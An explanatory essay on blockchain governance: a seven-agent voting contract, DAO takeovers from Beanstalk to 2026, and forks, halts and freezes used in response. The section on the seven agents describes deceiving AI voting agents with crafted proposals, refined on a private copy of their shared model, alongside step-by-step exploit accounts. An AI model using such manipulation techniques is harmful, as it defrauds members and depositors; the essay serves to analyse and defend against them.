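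The shared provider exposes another fault in the original code. Only agents can call `propose`, and H can decide only on a proposal that is already open. If all seven agents disappear at once, nobody can open one. Even with a valid key and the full balance still on the ledger, H would be unable to move the funds, as Parity's customers were.

The designers could let H make proposals too, but then a thief who stole H's key could empty the budget without also stealing an agent's. A better repair is to replace H with a multisignature wallet that needs two of three people. At the same 10 per cent rate, the chance that two of the three are gone after three years is 18 per cent, compared with 27 per cent for one person, and a thief has to steal two keys instead of one. The firms should also test the wallet, for example by having an agent send it a one-dollar proposal every month. If nobody answers,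 five agents still have time to vote to move the budget to a contract with a working address.

### Replacing voters

The obvious remedy is to let the group replace lost agents. If it always did so within a month, each agent would be missing less than 1 per cent of the time. If losses were also independent, the chance that three were missing at any given moment would be roughly 1 in 50,000.

However, someone has to approve the replacements. If approval takes five votes, the group can replace two lost agents, but if three are lost before any is replaced, only four are left to vote and the group can't replace them. If approval takes four votes, X's four agents can vote out Y's three, put in agents of their own and spend the budget. An attacker needs only the lower of the two thresholds, so an easier rule for replacing voters weakens the rule for spending.

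X and Y could avoid this by each holding a key that replaces only its own agents. Neither would gain votes at the other's expense. But someone could then control four votes by stealing X's replacement key instead of four separate keys. Y could also sell its seats to a stranger X would never have accepted.

### Expiry dates

The contract could instead end on a fixed date and return any remaining funds to X and Y in agreed shares. No one has to vote for this, so it works even if every agent is gone. This design would have helped Parity's customers only if the refund code had been in the wallets themselves.

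As an expiry date approaches, a party that wants its money back has more reason to block approvals. If Y comes to regret its investment, it can tell its three agents to approve nothing and wait for the refund, which works unless H overrules them. The refund addresses are also fixed, so if the key to one is lost, nobody can recover the money sent there.

Expiry can also apply to single voters. A rule might remove any agent that has not voted for 90 days, without anyone's approval. This clears out agents that no longer run, but an attacker who can keep Y's server offline for that long can also get Y's agents removed without stealing a key.

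### A falling quorum

A falling quorum lowers the number of votes needed when voters go missing. For instance, the contract could require votes from five-sevenths of the agents that have voted in the past 30 days, rounded up. Seven active agents would need five votes, five would need four, and three would need all three. The group could keep working after losing four of its seven members.

An attacker with three keys could originally only block decisions. Under the falling quorum, the same attacker could knock the other four agents offline for 30 days and then spend the whole budget with three votes. In the worst case, those four agents all depend on one model, its retirement takes them offline, and the attacker only has to wait.

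A version that lowers each proposal's quorum the longer the proposal stays open is even worse. The agents cannot vote no, so a proposal that four healthy agents oppose would eventually pass with three votes.

The designers can make these rules safer by adding a 30-day timelock before an agent loses its seat or stops counting towards the quorum. During that time, either the agent or its owner could cancel the change with one signature, with the owner signing from a separate device. A dead agent with no owner would still lose its seat. To remove a working agent, an attacker would have to silence both the agent and its owner for all 30 days. The owner's key would have to be limited to cancelling these changes, so that anyone who stole it could keep a dead agent on the list but could not cast its vote.

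## Do fixed voting rules prevent takeover? Governance attacks from Beanstalk to 2026

Low turnout can leave a group unable to decide anything, or let an outsider decide for it. In a governance attack, someone takes control by following the voting system's rules, usually by collecting enough votes to pass a proposal that pays them. The contract runs exactly as written, so making its code immutable does not stop the attack.

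Most of the evidence comes from DAOs whose members vote with governance tokens, which anyone can buy, usually with one vote per token. DAOs count tokens rather than people because one person can create any number of blockchain addresses. Feichtinger, Fritsch and colleagues (2024), in *SoK*, studied 28 attacks and other incidents at DAOs. Fourteen involved a large holding of tokens, nine exploited voters' habits or the websites they vote through, nine exploited faulty code, and four involved bribery. Eight incidents combined methods. But the critical weaknesses that auditors had reported were almost all in code. The list of incidents comes from web searches and conversations with experts, so it probably misses small attacks that nobody wrote about.

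### Beanstalk: a majority for one transaction

Beanstalk issued a coin on Ethereum whose price its developers tried to hold at one dollar. Users who deposited assets received voting power in return, and anyone with more than 0.1 per cent of the total could propose a change. The blog post *Governance Hacking* explains that Beanstalk's white paper also provided an emergency route. Once a proposal was 24 hours old, a majority of more than two-thirds could put it into effect immediately. Immunefi's *Hack Analysis* reprints the function, which in simplified form reads:

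```
emergencyCommit(proposal):
    only if the proposal exists and voting on it is still open
    only if it is at least 24 hours old
    only if it has two-thirds of the votes
    execute it now
```

The attack of 17 April 2022 met every condition:

1. The attacker deposited some of Beanstalk's own coins to gain the right to make proposals, then submitted one that claimed to donate money to Ukraine. Its code sent Beanstalk's assets to the attacker.
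2. The attacker waited 24 hours.
3. In a single transaction, the attacker took out a flash loan of about $1 billion. A flash loan needs no collateral, because the borrower must repay it before the transaction ends. If the borrower does not repay, the chain undoes the whole transaction.
4. The attacker deposited the borrowed money with Beanstalk, which gave the attacker more than two-thirds of the votes.
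5. The attacker voted for the proposal and called `emergencyCommit`, which ran the attacker's code with control of Beanstalk's assets.
6. The attacker repaid the loan and kept what was left.

CertiK's *Revisiting Beanstalk Farms Exploit* puts Beanstalk's loss at about $182 million and the attacker's profit at about $76 million. In Beanstalk Farms' *Beanstalk Governance Exploit* (2022), the developers counted roughly $77 million in stolen user assets, excluding Beanstalk's own tokens. The value of those tokens before the attack presumably explains much of the gap between the loss and the profit. Writers often confuse the two totals. Blockaid's *Governance Takeovers*, for instance, says the attacker took $182 million. The distinction matters because only the attacker's profit, and not the larger loss that a bad rule caused users, helps explain why someone would attack.

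The 24-hour wait before the vote gave members time to read the proposal. Anyone who checked that day would have seen too little support for it to pass, because the votes that passed it did not exist yet. Veridise's *Flash loan governance vulnerability* attributes the failure to a contract that measured voting power at the moment of the vote instead of at an earlier checkpoint. The project's leaders admitted this in a summary that The Paypers quotes.

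The emergency route was an escalation rule. It let a large majority make urgent decisions without the ordinary vote, much as the seven-agent rule lets H decide deadlocks. Both sets of designers skipped some of the usual safeguards because they trusted whoever would decide at the second stage. Beanstalk's designers assumed that two-thirds of the votes would mean broad agreement, and the seven-agent rule's designers assumed that nobody would have stolen H's key.

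Beanstalk's auditor, Omniscia, said the live code differed from the code it had examined. The developers disputed this, according to Blockworks' *Algo Stablecoin Protocol Beanstalk Cut Down by Governance Hijack*. But the two-thirds route was in the white paper, so a reviewer who compared the code with the white paper would have found that the code worked as intended.

### Approving one thing and getting another

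In May 2023 an attacker took over Tornado Cash, a service that hides where cryptocurrency payments come from. The attacker bought voting tokens and submitted a copy of a proposal that members had already accepted. According to the security firm Neodyme, the attacker described the logic as identical but had added a function that let the proposal's contract delete itself. After members approved the proposal, the attacker deleted the contract and put different code at the same address.

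The new code gave the attacker control of the voting system. According to Protos' *Tornado Cash DAO faces ‘malicious’ governance attack, researchers warn*, the attacker sold around $800,000 of tokens and then submitted a proposal to give up the extra votes. Members had in effect approved an address, and the voting rule did not require the code there to stay the same. Ethereum's 2024 restriction on deleting contracts blocks this particular swap. A more general protection is to record a hash of the approved code and compare it with the code at the address just before execution.

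A hash would not help voters who misunderstand what they are approving. In 2026 someone proposed a "deflationary economic model" for Tornado Cash that, according to one security researcher, would have replaced the governance address with a lookalike sharing its first 15 characters. Sometimes the voting website is at fault. Feichtinger and colleagues describe a bug in Tally, a popular voting site, that recorded votes against proposals as votes in favour for almost four months in 2021. They found no evidence that it changed a result, but nobody could correct the votes, because votes on the chain are final.

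### When an attack pays

Buying votes is especially attractive, according to Feichtinger and colleagues, when the treasury is worth more than the votes needed to control it. They leave the governance token itself out of the treasury's value, because its price is likely to fall after an attack. The attacker's profit is

Profit = *A* − (*B* − *R*) − *F*

where *A* is the value the attacker can take, *B* the price of the votes, *R* what the attacker gets back by selling or returning them, and *F* the fees and bribes.

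A governance attack can be profitable even when the votes cost more than the assets they control. The usual test is whether the cost of the votes is less than the value of those assets, or *B* < *A*. It is a useful warning sign, but by that test Beanstalk would have looked safe. The attacker borrowed about $1 billion to take $76 million, so *B* was about 13 times *A*. The attack was still profitable because the attacker got nearly all of the $1 billion back within the same transaction and paid only fees.

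When voters choose between yes and no, *B* is the token's price times the number of tokens the attacker needs. That number is the quorum or just over the number of opposing votes, whichever is larger. Either a high quorum or active opposition therefore protects the treasury. In the summer of 2026, attackers found several organisations that had neither.

### The takeovers of 2026

Blockaid, which sells a service that checks transactions before anyone signs them, counted at least seven takeovers between 9 June and 6 August, with total losses of about $22 million. The first target was Token of Power, an Ethereum token with a supply of only 16,384. An attacker bought just over half of them and, because there was no timelock, could propose, approve and execute a change in one transaction. The change created 10 billion new tokens for the attacker, who sold them for about $1.59 million.

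BonkDAO, which lost the most, controlled a treasury on the Solana blockchain. A proposal needed votes from only 1 per cent of the token supply and took effect as soon as voting closed. On 30 June someone proposed a new "Sowellian" model of governance. Protos' *Single address votes 99.9% to drain BONK treasury of $21M* reports that the proposal listed just two actions, adding metadata and sending 4.4 trillion tokens to a named address. Anyone could read the proposal's actions for six days.

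The attacker bought and borrowed 882 billion tokens, about 0.3 per cent more than the quorum, and voted on the last day. According to Rekt's anonymous article *BonkDAO*, the tokens cost $4.4 million and the treasury lost $19.3 million. Only seven wallets voted, although the organisation had 18,000 members. The blockchain analysis firm Chainalysis values the attacker's tokens at $8 million, which would still be well under half of what the treasury lost. The voting wallet began selling about an hour after the theft and raised $5.3 million, so the net cost was much lower on either estimate.

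Some observers doubted that this was an attack. A cryptocurrency adviser known as Ogle asked, "isn't this just a functioning DAO?" Taylor Monahan, a security expert, said the definition of a governance attack was "pretty subjective and loosely defined", and that whether this one was also wire fraud was a separate question. Members had accepted a 1 per cent quorum, but it is hard to believe they meant to let someone who bought that 1 per cent over a weekend take the whole treasury.

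An attacker who had locked up around $600 of BarnBridge's voting tokens took less, about $777,000. The money came from about 50 users, not the treasury. Years earlier, they had given BarnBridge's contracts permission to move their dollar tokens and had never withdrawn it. The vote let the attacker replace one of those contracts and use the old permissions. A designer who looked only at the treasury would have underestimated *A*.

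On 23 August, Term Finance, a lending service on Ethereum, lost about $8.5 million from its vaults, which are pools of deposits invested by managers called curators. Each vault had its own voting contract. Depositors had to convert their shares into voting tokens before they could vote, and almost nobody did. Nexus Mutual's *Term Finance Governance Takeover* counts five proposals in the preceding year that received no votes.

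The attacker bought 0.485 shares of the main vault for half an ether, about $951 according to Sentora's *Governance as an Attack Surface*. Converting them gave the attacker 90.66 per cent of that vault's votes, and the attack later took more than 2,800 ether from it. The attacker also put $5 into each of five smaller vaults and, according to Nexus Mutual, held every vote there. Nexus Mutual's headline figure of "less than $30" counts only those five vaults.

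The attacker then copied the wording of Term's routine notices. Defiprime's *Term Finance* explains that depositors voted yes on these notices to veto a curator's change, which would otherwise go through. This made sense for small changes, which would have stalled if they needed approval and depositors ignored them. The attacker's version looked like another chance to object, but a yes vote approved 17 actions that emptied the vault. The attacker voted yes, waited out the roughly six-day voting period, and executed the actions.

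In September someone spent about $20,200 on the voting tokens of Neutron, a blockchain in maintenance mode since June, and used them to pass a proposal called "AI Agent Takeover". The proposal gave the attacker control of two applications holding $9.5 million. White's *Projects on the defunct Neutron chain lose $1.8 million to governance attack* reports that the attacker took about $1.8 million before the people running Neutron and the neighbouring Cosmos Hub halted both chains. Protos' *Cosmos hub halts for 24 hours after Neutron governance attack* gives the proposal's title, but neither account mentions any other link to AI. The title could be a joke or a disguise, and it isn't evidence that an agent planned the attack or voted in it.

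The table compares what attackers paid for votes, or borrowed, with what they took.

| Attack | Votes bought or borrowed | Taken | Taken per dollar of votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beanstalk, 2022 | about $1 billion | $76 million | $0.08 |
| BonkDAO, 2026 | $4.4 million | $19.3 million | $4.40 |
| Neutron, 2026 | $20,200 | $1.8 million | $89 |
| BarnBridge, 2026 | $600 | $777,000 | about $1,300 |
| Term, 2026 | $976 | $8.5 million | about $8,700 |

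If the Neutron attacker had got away with all $9.5 million, the figure would have been $470. The list contains mostly successful attacks, so it does not show how often attempts fail. Hypernative's *The Bonk DAO Governance Drain* (2026) reports that a nearly identical proposal at another project, Reserve, failed within 24 hours because voters noticed it. The comparison is useful, although Hypernative sells monitoring and Reserve appears to be the customer it credits with stopping that proposal.

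### Why a safe threshold becomes unsafe

Suppose a DAO launches with 10 million tokens worth $2 each, a treasury of $2 million in other currencies, and a quorum of 400,000 votes. Holders of 1.5 million tokens follow its proposals and would vote against a theft. An attacker would have to spend more than $3 million to outvote them, which is more than the treasury holds. Three years later, the project has lost popularity, the token trades at 10 cents, and the regular voters have left. The treasury and the voting rule are unchanged, but an attacker now needs only the 400,000 votes for the quorum, which cost $40,000.

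Neutron and BarnBridge look like real examples, since people had left valuable assets or permissions behind in projects whose votes had become cheap. Low participation is common even in active DAOs. Feichtinger and colleagues examined 26 DAOs and found that, on average, only 5 per cent of all tokens were used in recent votes. Only two of the DAOs had enough tokens for sale on the two largest decentralised exchanges for a buyer to match the average vote. But they warned that they had left out centralised exchanges, and BonkDAO's attacker bought on two of these, Bybit and Binance.

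Indexed Finance, which managed investment portfolios, lost most of its following after a hack in 2021. In November 2023 an attacker spent ten hours buying its tokens and proposed taking over the remaining assets. Members narrowly voted the proposal down. Six days later someone else tried with more tokens, and members did not have enough votes to stop them. But members had already proposed moving the assets into a contract that nobody could control, and voting on that proposal would end first. The second attacker, who now stood to get nothing, accepted about $10,000 to withdraw. The members' only credible threat was to make the assets permanently inaccessible. Afterwards they handed control to a multisignature wallet run by former contributors.

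Raising the quorum would protect against cheap takeovers, but it could also stop an organisation with few active voters from doing anything. The blog post *Governance Exploits in Disguise* argues that most projects accept the risk of a takeover so they can keep working. In its example, a coalition at Compound, a large lending platform, passed a proposal in 2024 to move about $24 million of tokens into a product the coalition controlled. Most holders did not mobilise in time to stop it.

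If a quorum is immutable, its designers have to guess the future token price, turnout and value of the assets, and an error in any of these could make an attack profitable. An adjustable quorum lets members respond as conditions change. According to Castle Labs' *Exploring the Viability of Governance Attacks*, Arbitrum's DAO commissioned research on the likely return from an attack, partly to help it decide whether to adjust its quorum. But if the quorum is adjustable, an attacker who wins one vote can also lower it for the next.

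### Delays, snapshots and waiting periods

MakerDAO, which issues another dollar coin, introduced a 24-hour delay between vote and execution in 2020. Beanstalk's 24-hour wait came before the vote. If it had come after, the attacker would have had to repay the loan a day before receiving any money, and members would have seen a proposal that suddenly had two-thirds support. The delay would not have cancelled the votes, so someone would also have needed the power to stop the proposal.

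Such a delay might have saved BonkDAO. Its team acknowledged the theft about eight hours after voting closed, which would have left 16 hours to cancel the transfer, if anyone had the power to do so. Moonwell, a lending platform, faced a similar attempt in 2026. BingX's *Attacker Spends $1,808 to Table Moonwell Governance Proposal Seeking Full Control* reports that about $1,800 of tokens were enough to take a hostile proposal past the quorum. But a group with a multisignature wallet, called the "Break Glass Guardian", could revoke the attacker's access whatever the result of the vote, according to an article on MEXC.

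Term also had a delay. The Block's *DeFi lending protocol Term Finance loses an estimated $8.5 million to governance* (2026) reports that it lasted seven days and that depositors could veto changes. But a vote could change the delay itself. According to Rekt's *Term Labs*, the first of the attacker's 17 actions set it to zero, so the rest ran immediately. A fixed minimum delay would have prevented this, which is one of the strongest arguments for immutability in these cases. BlockSec's *~$10.26M Lost* (2026) adds that nobody could cancel the proposal during the vote.

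A snapshot counts votes according to who held tokens at an earlier block. This defeats a flash loan, because the borrower had no tokens then. After Beanstalk, the security firm Sigma Prime recommended snapshots that cover several blocks and a rule that voting and execution must happen in different blocks. Yet in 2026 an attacker used votes borrowed for a single block to take over Unicly, which is also on Blockaid's list. Snapshots do little against someone who buys tokens two days early, as BonkDAO's attacker did.

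Fixed voting rules can even shut out defenders. Term's contract took its snapshot when someone made a proposal, so the attacker chose the moment and held 90.66 per cent of the votes from then on. The largest depositor in the main vault converted about 2,837 shares into votes, but only after the theft. Those votes would not have counted even if the depositor had converted the shares on the day the proposal was made. A better rule would delay the snapshot until a few days after the proposal was announced. An attacker could use those days to buy more votes, but would have to outbid a depositor with nearly 6,000 times as many shares.

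Some DAOs also weight votes by time. At Curve, an exchange, members get more votes the longer they lock up their tokens. An attacker then can't sell immediately, so *R* shrinks as the token's price falls. A lock-up alone would not have saved BonkDAO, because the attacker would have made about $15 million even if every voting token had become worthless. But if newly bought tokens had carried a tenth of a vote each, meeting the quorum would have cost $44 million at the same price, more than twice what the treasury lost.

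Attackers can get around the waiting period by paying people who have already served it. Paladin Lending let users rent votes without buying tokens, although Feichtinger and colleagues found that it offered too few tokens for an attack. Researchers have also built prototypes of "Dark DAOs", which would hide such deals so that other voters could not respond.

BlockSec recommends an absolute minimum for participation. Term's minimum was 5 per cent of converted shares, and almost nobody held any. One depositor alone had 2,837 shares, so if the minimum had been 5 per cent of all shares, the attacker would have needed at least 142, worth about 146 ether. That is almost 300 times what the attacker paid, but just over a twentieth of what the vault lost.

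A spending cap reduces *A*. If BonkDAO's contract had limited payments to 1 per cent of the treasury per week, an attacker could have taken about $193,000 a week. An attacker who could not resell the tokens would have needed 23 weeks to recover $4.4 million, which would have given members time to respond. But a cap gives no protection if the same vote can raise it, or can authorise other actions such as creating tokens or replacing code.

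### Seven keys, fewer than seven judgments

The contract for agents A1 to A7 has a fixed list of voters, so nobody can buy a majority on an exchange. Agents may also be less likely to neglect their duties, because a program can examine every proposal. The BonkDAO proposal contained only two actions, one of which transferred 4.4 trillion tokens, and an agent told to compare titles with actions would probably have objected. Open systems, in which strangers' agents gain votes by staking money, more closely resemble DAOs. In a closed group, the greater danger is that the votes from several keys all depend on the same judgment.

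Suppose five of the seven agents are copies of one program with the same instructions. The contract counts their signatures as five separate votes, but a trick that works on one copy will probably work on all five. If a trick has a 10 per cent chance of deceiving each agent, and the seven respond independently, the chance that it deceives at least five is about 0.02 per cent. If the copies always respond alike, the chance is 10 per cent, over 500 times higher. An attacker who deceives one copy then gets all five votes, so *B* falls although the threshold stays the same.

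Firms could require a signed statement of which code each agent runs and reject duplicates. That would catch only exact copies, because changing one word of an agent's instructions would change the hash but probably not the agent's behavior.

Agents with different instructions can still share errors if they run on the same language model. Suppose each agent has a 20 per cent chance of approving a faulty release. Let *c* be the chance that a particular release is one on which all seven think alike, so that they are right or wrong together. On other releases they decide independently, and the chance that at least five are wrong is 0.47 per cent. The overall chance of approving a faulty release is

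P = 0.2*c* + 0.0047(1 − *c*)

| Chance that all agents think alike (*c*) | Faulty release gets five votes | Faulty release gets all seven votes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5% | 0.001% |
| 25% | 5.4% | 5.0% |
| 50% | 10.2% | 10.0% |
| 100% | 20.0% | 20.0% |

When the agents make a quarter of their decisions in common, the five-vote rule becomes about eleven times less reliable. Requiring unanimity, shown in the last column, would almost eliminate the error if the agents were independent, but would make hardly any difference at *c* = 50 per cent. These numbers are illustrative, and designers would have to measure *c* for the models they use, on the kinds of decision the group will make.

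Using different models helps more. If X's four agents run on one model and Y's three on another, five votes require support from both groups. Even if each group always votes as a block, the chance that both are wrong is 0.2 × 0.2, or 4 per cent, provided that the two models' errors are unrelated. But this arrangement also made a blocked vote most likely when a provider failed, so the firms would be making the group harder to mislead but easier to stall. Using four or more models, with no more than two agents on each, would ease both problems, because no single model could block a vote and approval would need votes from agents on at least three models.

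A persuasive message can also reach every agent at once, since they all read the same proposal. In 2023 an attacker preparing to steal from Synthetify, an inactive project on Solana, submitted more than 20 spam proposals over two months to see whether anyone would respond. An attacker targeting AI agents could do much of that preparation in private. If the agents run on a model that anyone can rent, the attacker could try thousands of wordings on a private copy and submit only the one that works best. The agents' owners would see only that proposal on the blockchain, without the earlier failed attempts that might have alerted them.

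Agents may also influence one another. Feichtinger and colleagues cite evidence from other kinds of voting that early results can sway uninformed voters, and anyone can see the running count on a public blockchain. To prevent this, a contract can collect a hash of each vote combined with a secret number, and have the agents reveal their votes only after all the hashes are in. This stops later agents from copying earlier votes, but it doesn't help if the same message persuaded them all.

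The designers could instead show the agents only a proposal's effects, such as the amount paid, the recipient and any change to the rules, and withhold the proposer's description. Neither the Ukrainian donation nor Term's false veto notice would then have misled them. But without the description, agents would find it harder to judge whether an honest payment is worth making.

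## Can outsiders still intervene, and at what cost? Forks, halts, pauses and freezes

Once an attacker has met a fixed contract's conditions and taken the money, the contract cannot recover it, but people outside it sometimes can. A blockchain's operators can move the money by adopting new software in a hard fork, or halt every contract on the chain by stopping block production. The holder of a pause key can stop a single contract. On some networks, a committee can freeze an address so that whoever has its key cannot spend the funds there. How final a fixed rule is therefore depends partly on who runs the chain and how quickly they can agree to act.

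### The hard fork of July 2016

The DAO's attacker took about 3.6 million ether on 17 June 2016 but could not spend it during the fund's 27-day lock or the 34-day exit process that followed. The fork took effect on 20 July, 33 days after the theft, so the 27-day lock alone would not have given Ethereum's community enough time to act.

Some volunteers acted sooner. On 21 June they used the attacker's method to move more than seven million ether, most of what remained in the fund, into other child DAOs. They needed no special authority because anyone could exploit the flaw. But these child DAOs had the same flaw, so the attacker could have entered them and repeated the attack.

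Some people wanted to do nothing and let the investors bear the loss. Developers at first preferred a soft fork, which tightens a chain's rules in a way that older software still accepts. Miners, who at the time put Ethereum's transactions in order, would refuse any transaction that took ether out of The DAO or its child DAOs. This would have trapped the stolen ether without returning it and left more time to decide.

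Shortly before the soft fork was due to start, researchers found a flaw in it. A miner normally collects a fee for running a transaction, even if the transaction fails. Under the soft fork, an attacker could send a transaction that did a great deal of computation and touched The DAO only at the end. The miner would have to run all of it before discovering that it was forbidden, then discard it and collect no fee. Anyone could have flooded the network for free, so the developers dropped the plan.

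The remaining option was the hard fork. At block 1,920,000, the new software moved the ether held by The DAO and its child DAOs into a contract that only paid out one ether for every 100 DAO tokens handed in. The fork left every other transaction on the chain in place.

Supporters of the fork said that nearly everyone recognised a theft and that a network less than a year old could correct one without serious damage. Doing nothing would also have left the attacker with over 4 per cent of all ether. Ethereum planned to let holders of ether replace miners in deciding which blocks were valid, so that share could have given the attacker influence over the network. Opponents answered that The DAO was one application among many, and that its investors had accepted terms that put the code first. If the community rescued them, it would owe the next victims an explanation for not doing the same. Opponents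 also feared that governments, seeing that Ethereum's developers could get balances changed, would start ordering them to do it.

In an informal vote weighted by ether, more than 85 per cent of votes favoured the fork, but those votes represented only about 5 per cent of all ether. The operators' choice of software is better evidence of what people wanted, because everyone who ran the chain had to choose a version. Most of the mining power moved to the new one.

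The minority kept the old chain running as Ethereum Classic. Everyone who had owned ether before the split owned the same amount on both chains afterward, and the attacker kept the stolen 3.6 million on the old one. A payment signed for one chain was also valid on the other, so anyone could copy it across. Some exchanges lost classic ether this way before they learned to separate the two.

### Why nobody rescued Parity's customers

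Opponents of the fork had predicted more requests to intervene. The largest came from the owners of 587 wallets, which froze in November 2017 when a stranger deleted the code library the wallets shared. These owners had some advantages over The DAO's investors, because no thief held the money, no deadline was approaching, and nobody disputed who owned it.

In 2016 Buterin had drafted EIP-156, a proposal to let people reclaim ether stuck in several common ways, and after the freeze people discussed whether to extend it to Parity's customers. In April 2018 a Parity employee filed EIP-999, which would have restored a corrected copy of the library at its old address. In a vote weighted by ether, about 55 per cent opposed it and 39 per cent supported it. Parity wrote one of the two main programs for running Ethereum, so it could have released the change anyway. Doing so would have risked a second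 split in the chain, and Parity did not release it.

Any general rule for such cases faced a security objection. Suppose Ethereum let the creator of a deleted contract put new code at the same address. A developer could publish a harmless contract, wait until auditors had approved it and users had given it permission to move their tokens, then delete it and put malicious code in its place. Everyone who had relied on the address would be exposed to the new code. An instruction added to Ethereum in 2019, which lets developers choose a contract's address in advance, accidentally made a version of this attack possible. The attacker who took over Tornado Cash in 2023 used it to replace the code that members had approved.

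A general rule would have treated all victims alike but weakened every contract on the chain. EIP-999 avoided that danger by naming a single address, which made it technically safer but much harder to defend, because it plainly favoured one group of victims. The chief beneficiary would have been Polkadot, a project founded by one of Parity's founders, and Parity had received a warning before the accident.

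Apart from the merits of their case, Parity's customers had the support of a smaller share of the network. The DAO held around 15 per cent of all ether and the frozen Parity wallets about half of 1 per cent, so most ether holders lost little if the Parity money stayed frozen.

### Balancer: one flaw, with and without a pause

The attack on the exchange Balancer on 3 November 2025 is close to a natural experiment on pause functions. Balancer's older and newer pools shared a flaw, but the older ones could no longer be paused because their pause period had expired.

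The flaw was that the contract recorded balances in very small whole units and dropped any fraction. Recording 8.9 units as 8 is an error of about 10 per cent, but dropping the same fraction from a balance of millions would not matter. The attacker first reduced a pool's balances to a few units, then made dozens of tiny trades in one batch. Each trade lowered the price that the contract calculated for a share of the pool, and the attacker bought shares at the false price and redeemed them at the real one.

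The thefts began at about 07:46 UTC, and the attacker took most of the money within about half an hour. Balancer's team put every pool it could still pause into a recovery mode, in which depositors could withdraw but nobody could trade. It could no longer pause the older pools, which bore most of the losses. Security firms' estimates of the total ranged from about $100 million to $128 million, partly because some included other projects that had copied Balancer's code.

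The comparison supports keeping a pause, but it cannot show how much the pause saved, because the pools differed in size and the attacker chose which to rob first. A pause may also come too late, since this attacker needed only about as long as the median response time of small groups of key holders in Elem and Talmon's sample.

Some victims got help from outside Balancer. Berachain, a blockchain whose main exchange ran a copy of Balancer's code, halted completely, and its operators later recovered about $12.8 million after the person who had taken it agreed to return it. StakeWise, which issues a token backed by staked ether, used its emergency powers to take back about $19 million of that token from the attacker. Depositors whose pools held plain ether had no issuer who could do this.

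### Stopping the whole chain

On many newer chains, including Cosmos Hub, validators do the work that miners did on Ethereum in 2016. They lock up tokens as a stake and vote on each block, which needs votes from validators holding more than two-thirds of the total stake. Validators holding just over a third can therefore stop the chain by not voting.

The Cosmos Hub was halted on 22 September 2026, after the hostile vote on the neighbouring chain Neutron. Protos reports that the last block before the halt was number 33,086,740. According to Whale Alert's *Cosmos Hub resumes after 24-hour outage* (2026), the outage lasted 24 hours and 48 minutes, and the attacker had staked the purchased votes only 12 minutes before the Neutron vote closed. Neutron's operators had also paused their chain, which trapped an estimated $5 million there.

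White reports that during the halt the validators also coordinated to move the attacker's ATOM, the Hub's currency, into a multisignature wallet controlled by a group of companies that run validators. They changed a balance without the owner's signature, as Ethereum's operators did in 2016, but in about a day instead of a month.

Reports differ on how much ATOM was secured. Protos gives 1.2 million, worth over $2.2 million, and Whale Alert gives 1.23 million, which is the same figure rounded less. White gives 1.73 million. A payment of a little over $300,000 was also due to return to the attacker's address at the restart, but at Protos's price that is about 165,000 ATOM, which would explain only a third of the gap. The lower figure is safer because two reports support it, though White may have used a later count.

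The halt also prevented everyone else on the Hub from making transfers for a day. A halt can also upset contracts that have nothing to do with the theft. Suppose the seven-agent contract had been on a chain that stopped for 24 hours and 48 minutes. Any proposal the agents had just opened would have passed its 24-hour limit before most of them could vote, because the limit keeps running during a halt. When the chain restarted, H alone could have approved the proposal. Designers can avoid this by measuring the limit in blocks, since a halted chain adds none.

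A halt also works only if someone notices the theft in time. In August 2026 an attacker robbed MANTRA, another chain built with Cosmos software. The Block's *Cosmos Labs says it wrongly cleared the bug* (2026) reports that MANTRA's alarms excluded transfers from the address the attacker used, because the chain's operators treated it as "immovable". The theft went undetected for nearly four hours. The halt caught about 38 million of the stolen tokens, but the attacker had already sent the other 94.7 per cent to an exchange.

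In early September the operators of Liquid Network, a chain tied to Bitcoin, halted it after someone withdrew almost 4,000 bitcoin, worth about $320 million. The halt made the money harder to cash out. The person claimed to be a well-meaning hacker and, after negotiation, returned 3,400 bitcoin and kept 600, worth about $48 million, according to White.

On 30 November Cosmos Hub's validators stopped the chain again, this time before anyone had stolen anything. *Cosmos Hub restarts after 12-hour halt for binary-only security patch* (Altcoinlog, 2026) reports that the halt lasted from 22:51 UTC until 11:05 the next morning. The fix came as a compiled program without its source code, because an attacker who compared the new code with the old could have found the flaw while most validators were still running the old version. The team skipped the usual vote of token holders for the same reason.

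Keeping the repair secret protected it, but validators had to install a program they could not read. The team published a hash of the file so that each validator could confirm it had the right one. A matching hash proves that the file came from the team unaltered, but not what the program does. A dishonest team, or an intruder in its systems, could give validators a program that moves balances in the same way.

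The halt also affected exchanges. According to Coin Insider's *Cosmos Hub Halted in Emergency Response*, Coinbase suspended deposits and withdrawals of ATOM and stopped accepting orders to buy or sell it at the market price. Kraken warned of delays.

### Arbitrum's nine signatures

Arbitrum is a network that processes transactions cheaply and records the results on Ethereum. Its token holders elect a Security Council of twelve people, any nine of whom can change the network's core contracts immediately in an emergency. In April 2026 the Council used this power to take money from a thief without interrupting other users.

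On 18 April attackers stole about $292 million from KelpDAO, which issues a token backed by staked ether. LayerZero, the company whose messaging system the attackers had compromised, blamed North Korea. They used the stolen tokens as collateral to borrow ordinary ether on Aave, the lending platform, and moved some of the proceeds to Arbitrum. Arbitrum's *Security Council Emergency Action* (2026) describes how the Council froze 30,765.67 ether there, worth about $71 million:

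1. The Council upgraded the Inbox, a contract on Ethereum through which messages reach Arbitrum. The new version had an extra function that could send a message as if it came from any address.
2. It used this function to send a transaction in the name of the thief's address, moving the ether to an address from which nobody can spend.
3. It put the old version of the Inbox back.

This all happened in a single transaction, so nobody else could use the extra function. To outsiders, the thief appeared to have sent the ether. CryptoPotato's *Arbitrum Freezes $70 Million in ETH Linked to KelpDAO Exploit* mentions a monitoring firm's report that the exploiter seemed to have burned (destroyed) exactly this sum.

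Arbitrum's post puts the freeze at 11:26 p.m. Eastern time on 21 April, but CryptoPotato gives the same hour on 20 April, when it was already 21 April in Europe. The earlier time better fits the network's public announcements, which are dated 21 April, and means the Council acted a little over two days after the theft.

The contract requires nine of the Council's twelve members to sign, and nine did, so the other three may not have needed to. Bitcoinist's *Arbitrum Acts Fast* (2026) instead treats the nine votes as a sign of how divided the Council was. Griff Green, one of the members, wrote that they had spent "countless hours" debating technical, practical, ethical and political questions. Law enforcement gave the Council information about the thief's identity.

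Critics can object to the power behind this freeze even if the freeze itself was right. In a reply to Arbitrum's post, Robby Greenfield called the result "unambiguously good" but described the function as "a general-purpose power embedded in the upgrade authority". Nine people had shown that they could act in the name of any address. Other participants, including one who wrote "Governance shouldn't rely on luck", asked for published rules on when the Council may use this power and who may request it.

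Published criteria would help people judge the Council's actions afterwards, but would not limit its power. Even if members promised to impersonate only proven thieves, they could still upgrade the Inbox to add the impersonation function again for any purpose. The Council could have done more than freeze the funds, so one defender was wrong to praise the freeze as an example of narrow authority. To limit that authority in code, Arbitrum would have to give up emergency upgrades, and so lose the ability to repair network flaws quickly.

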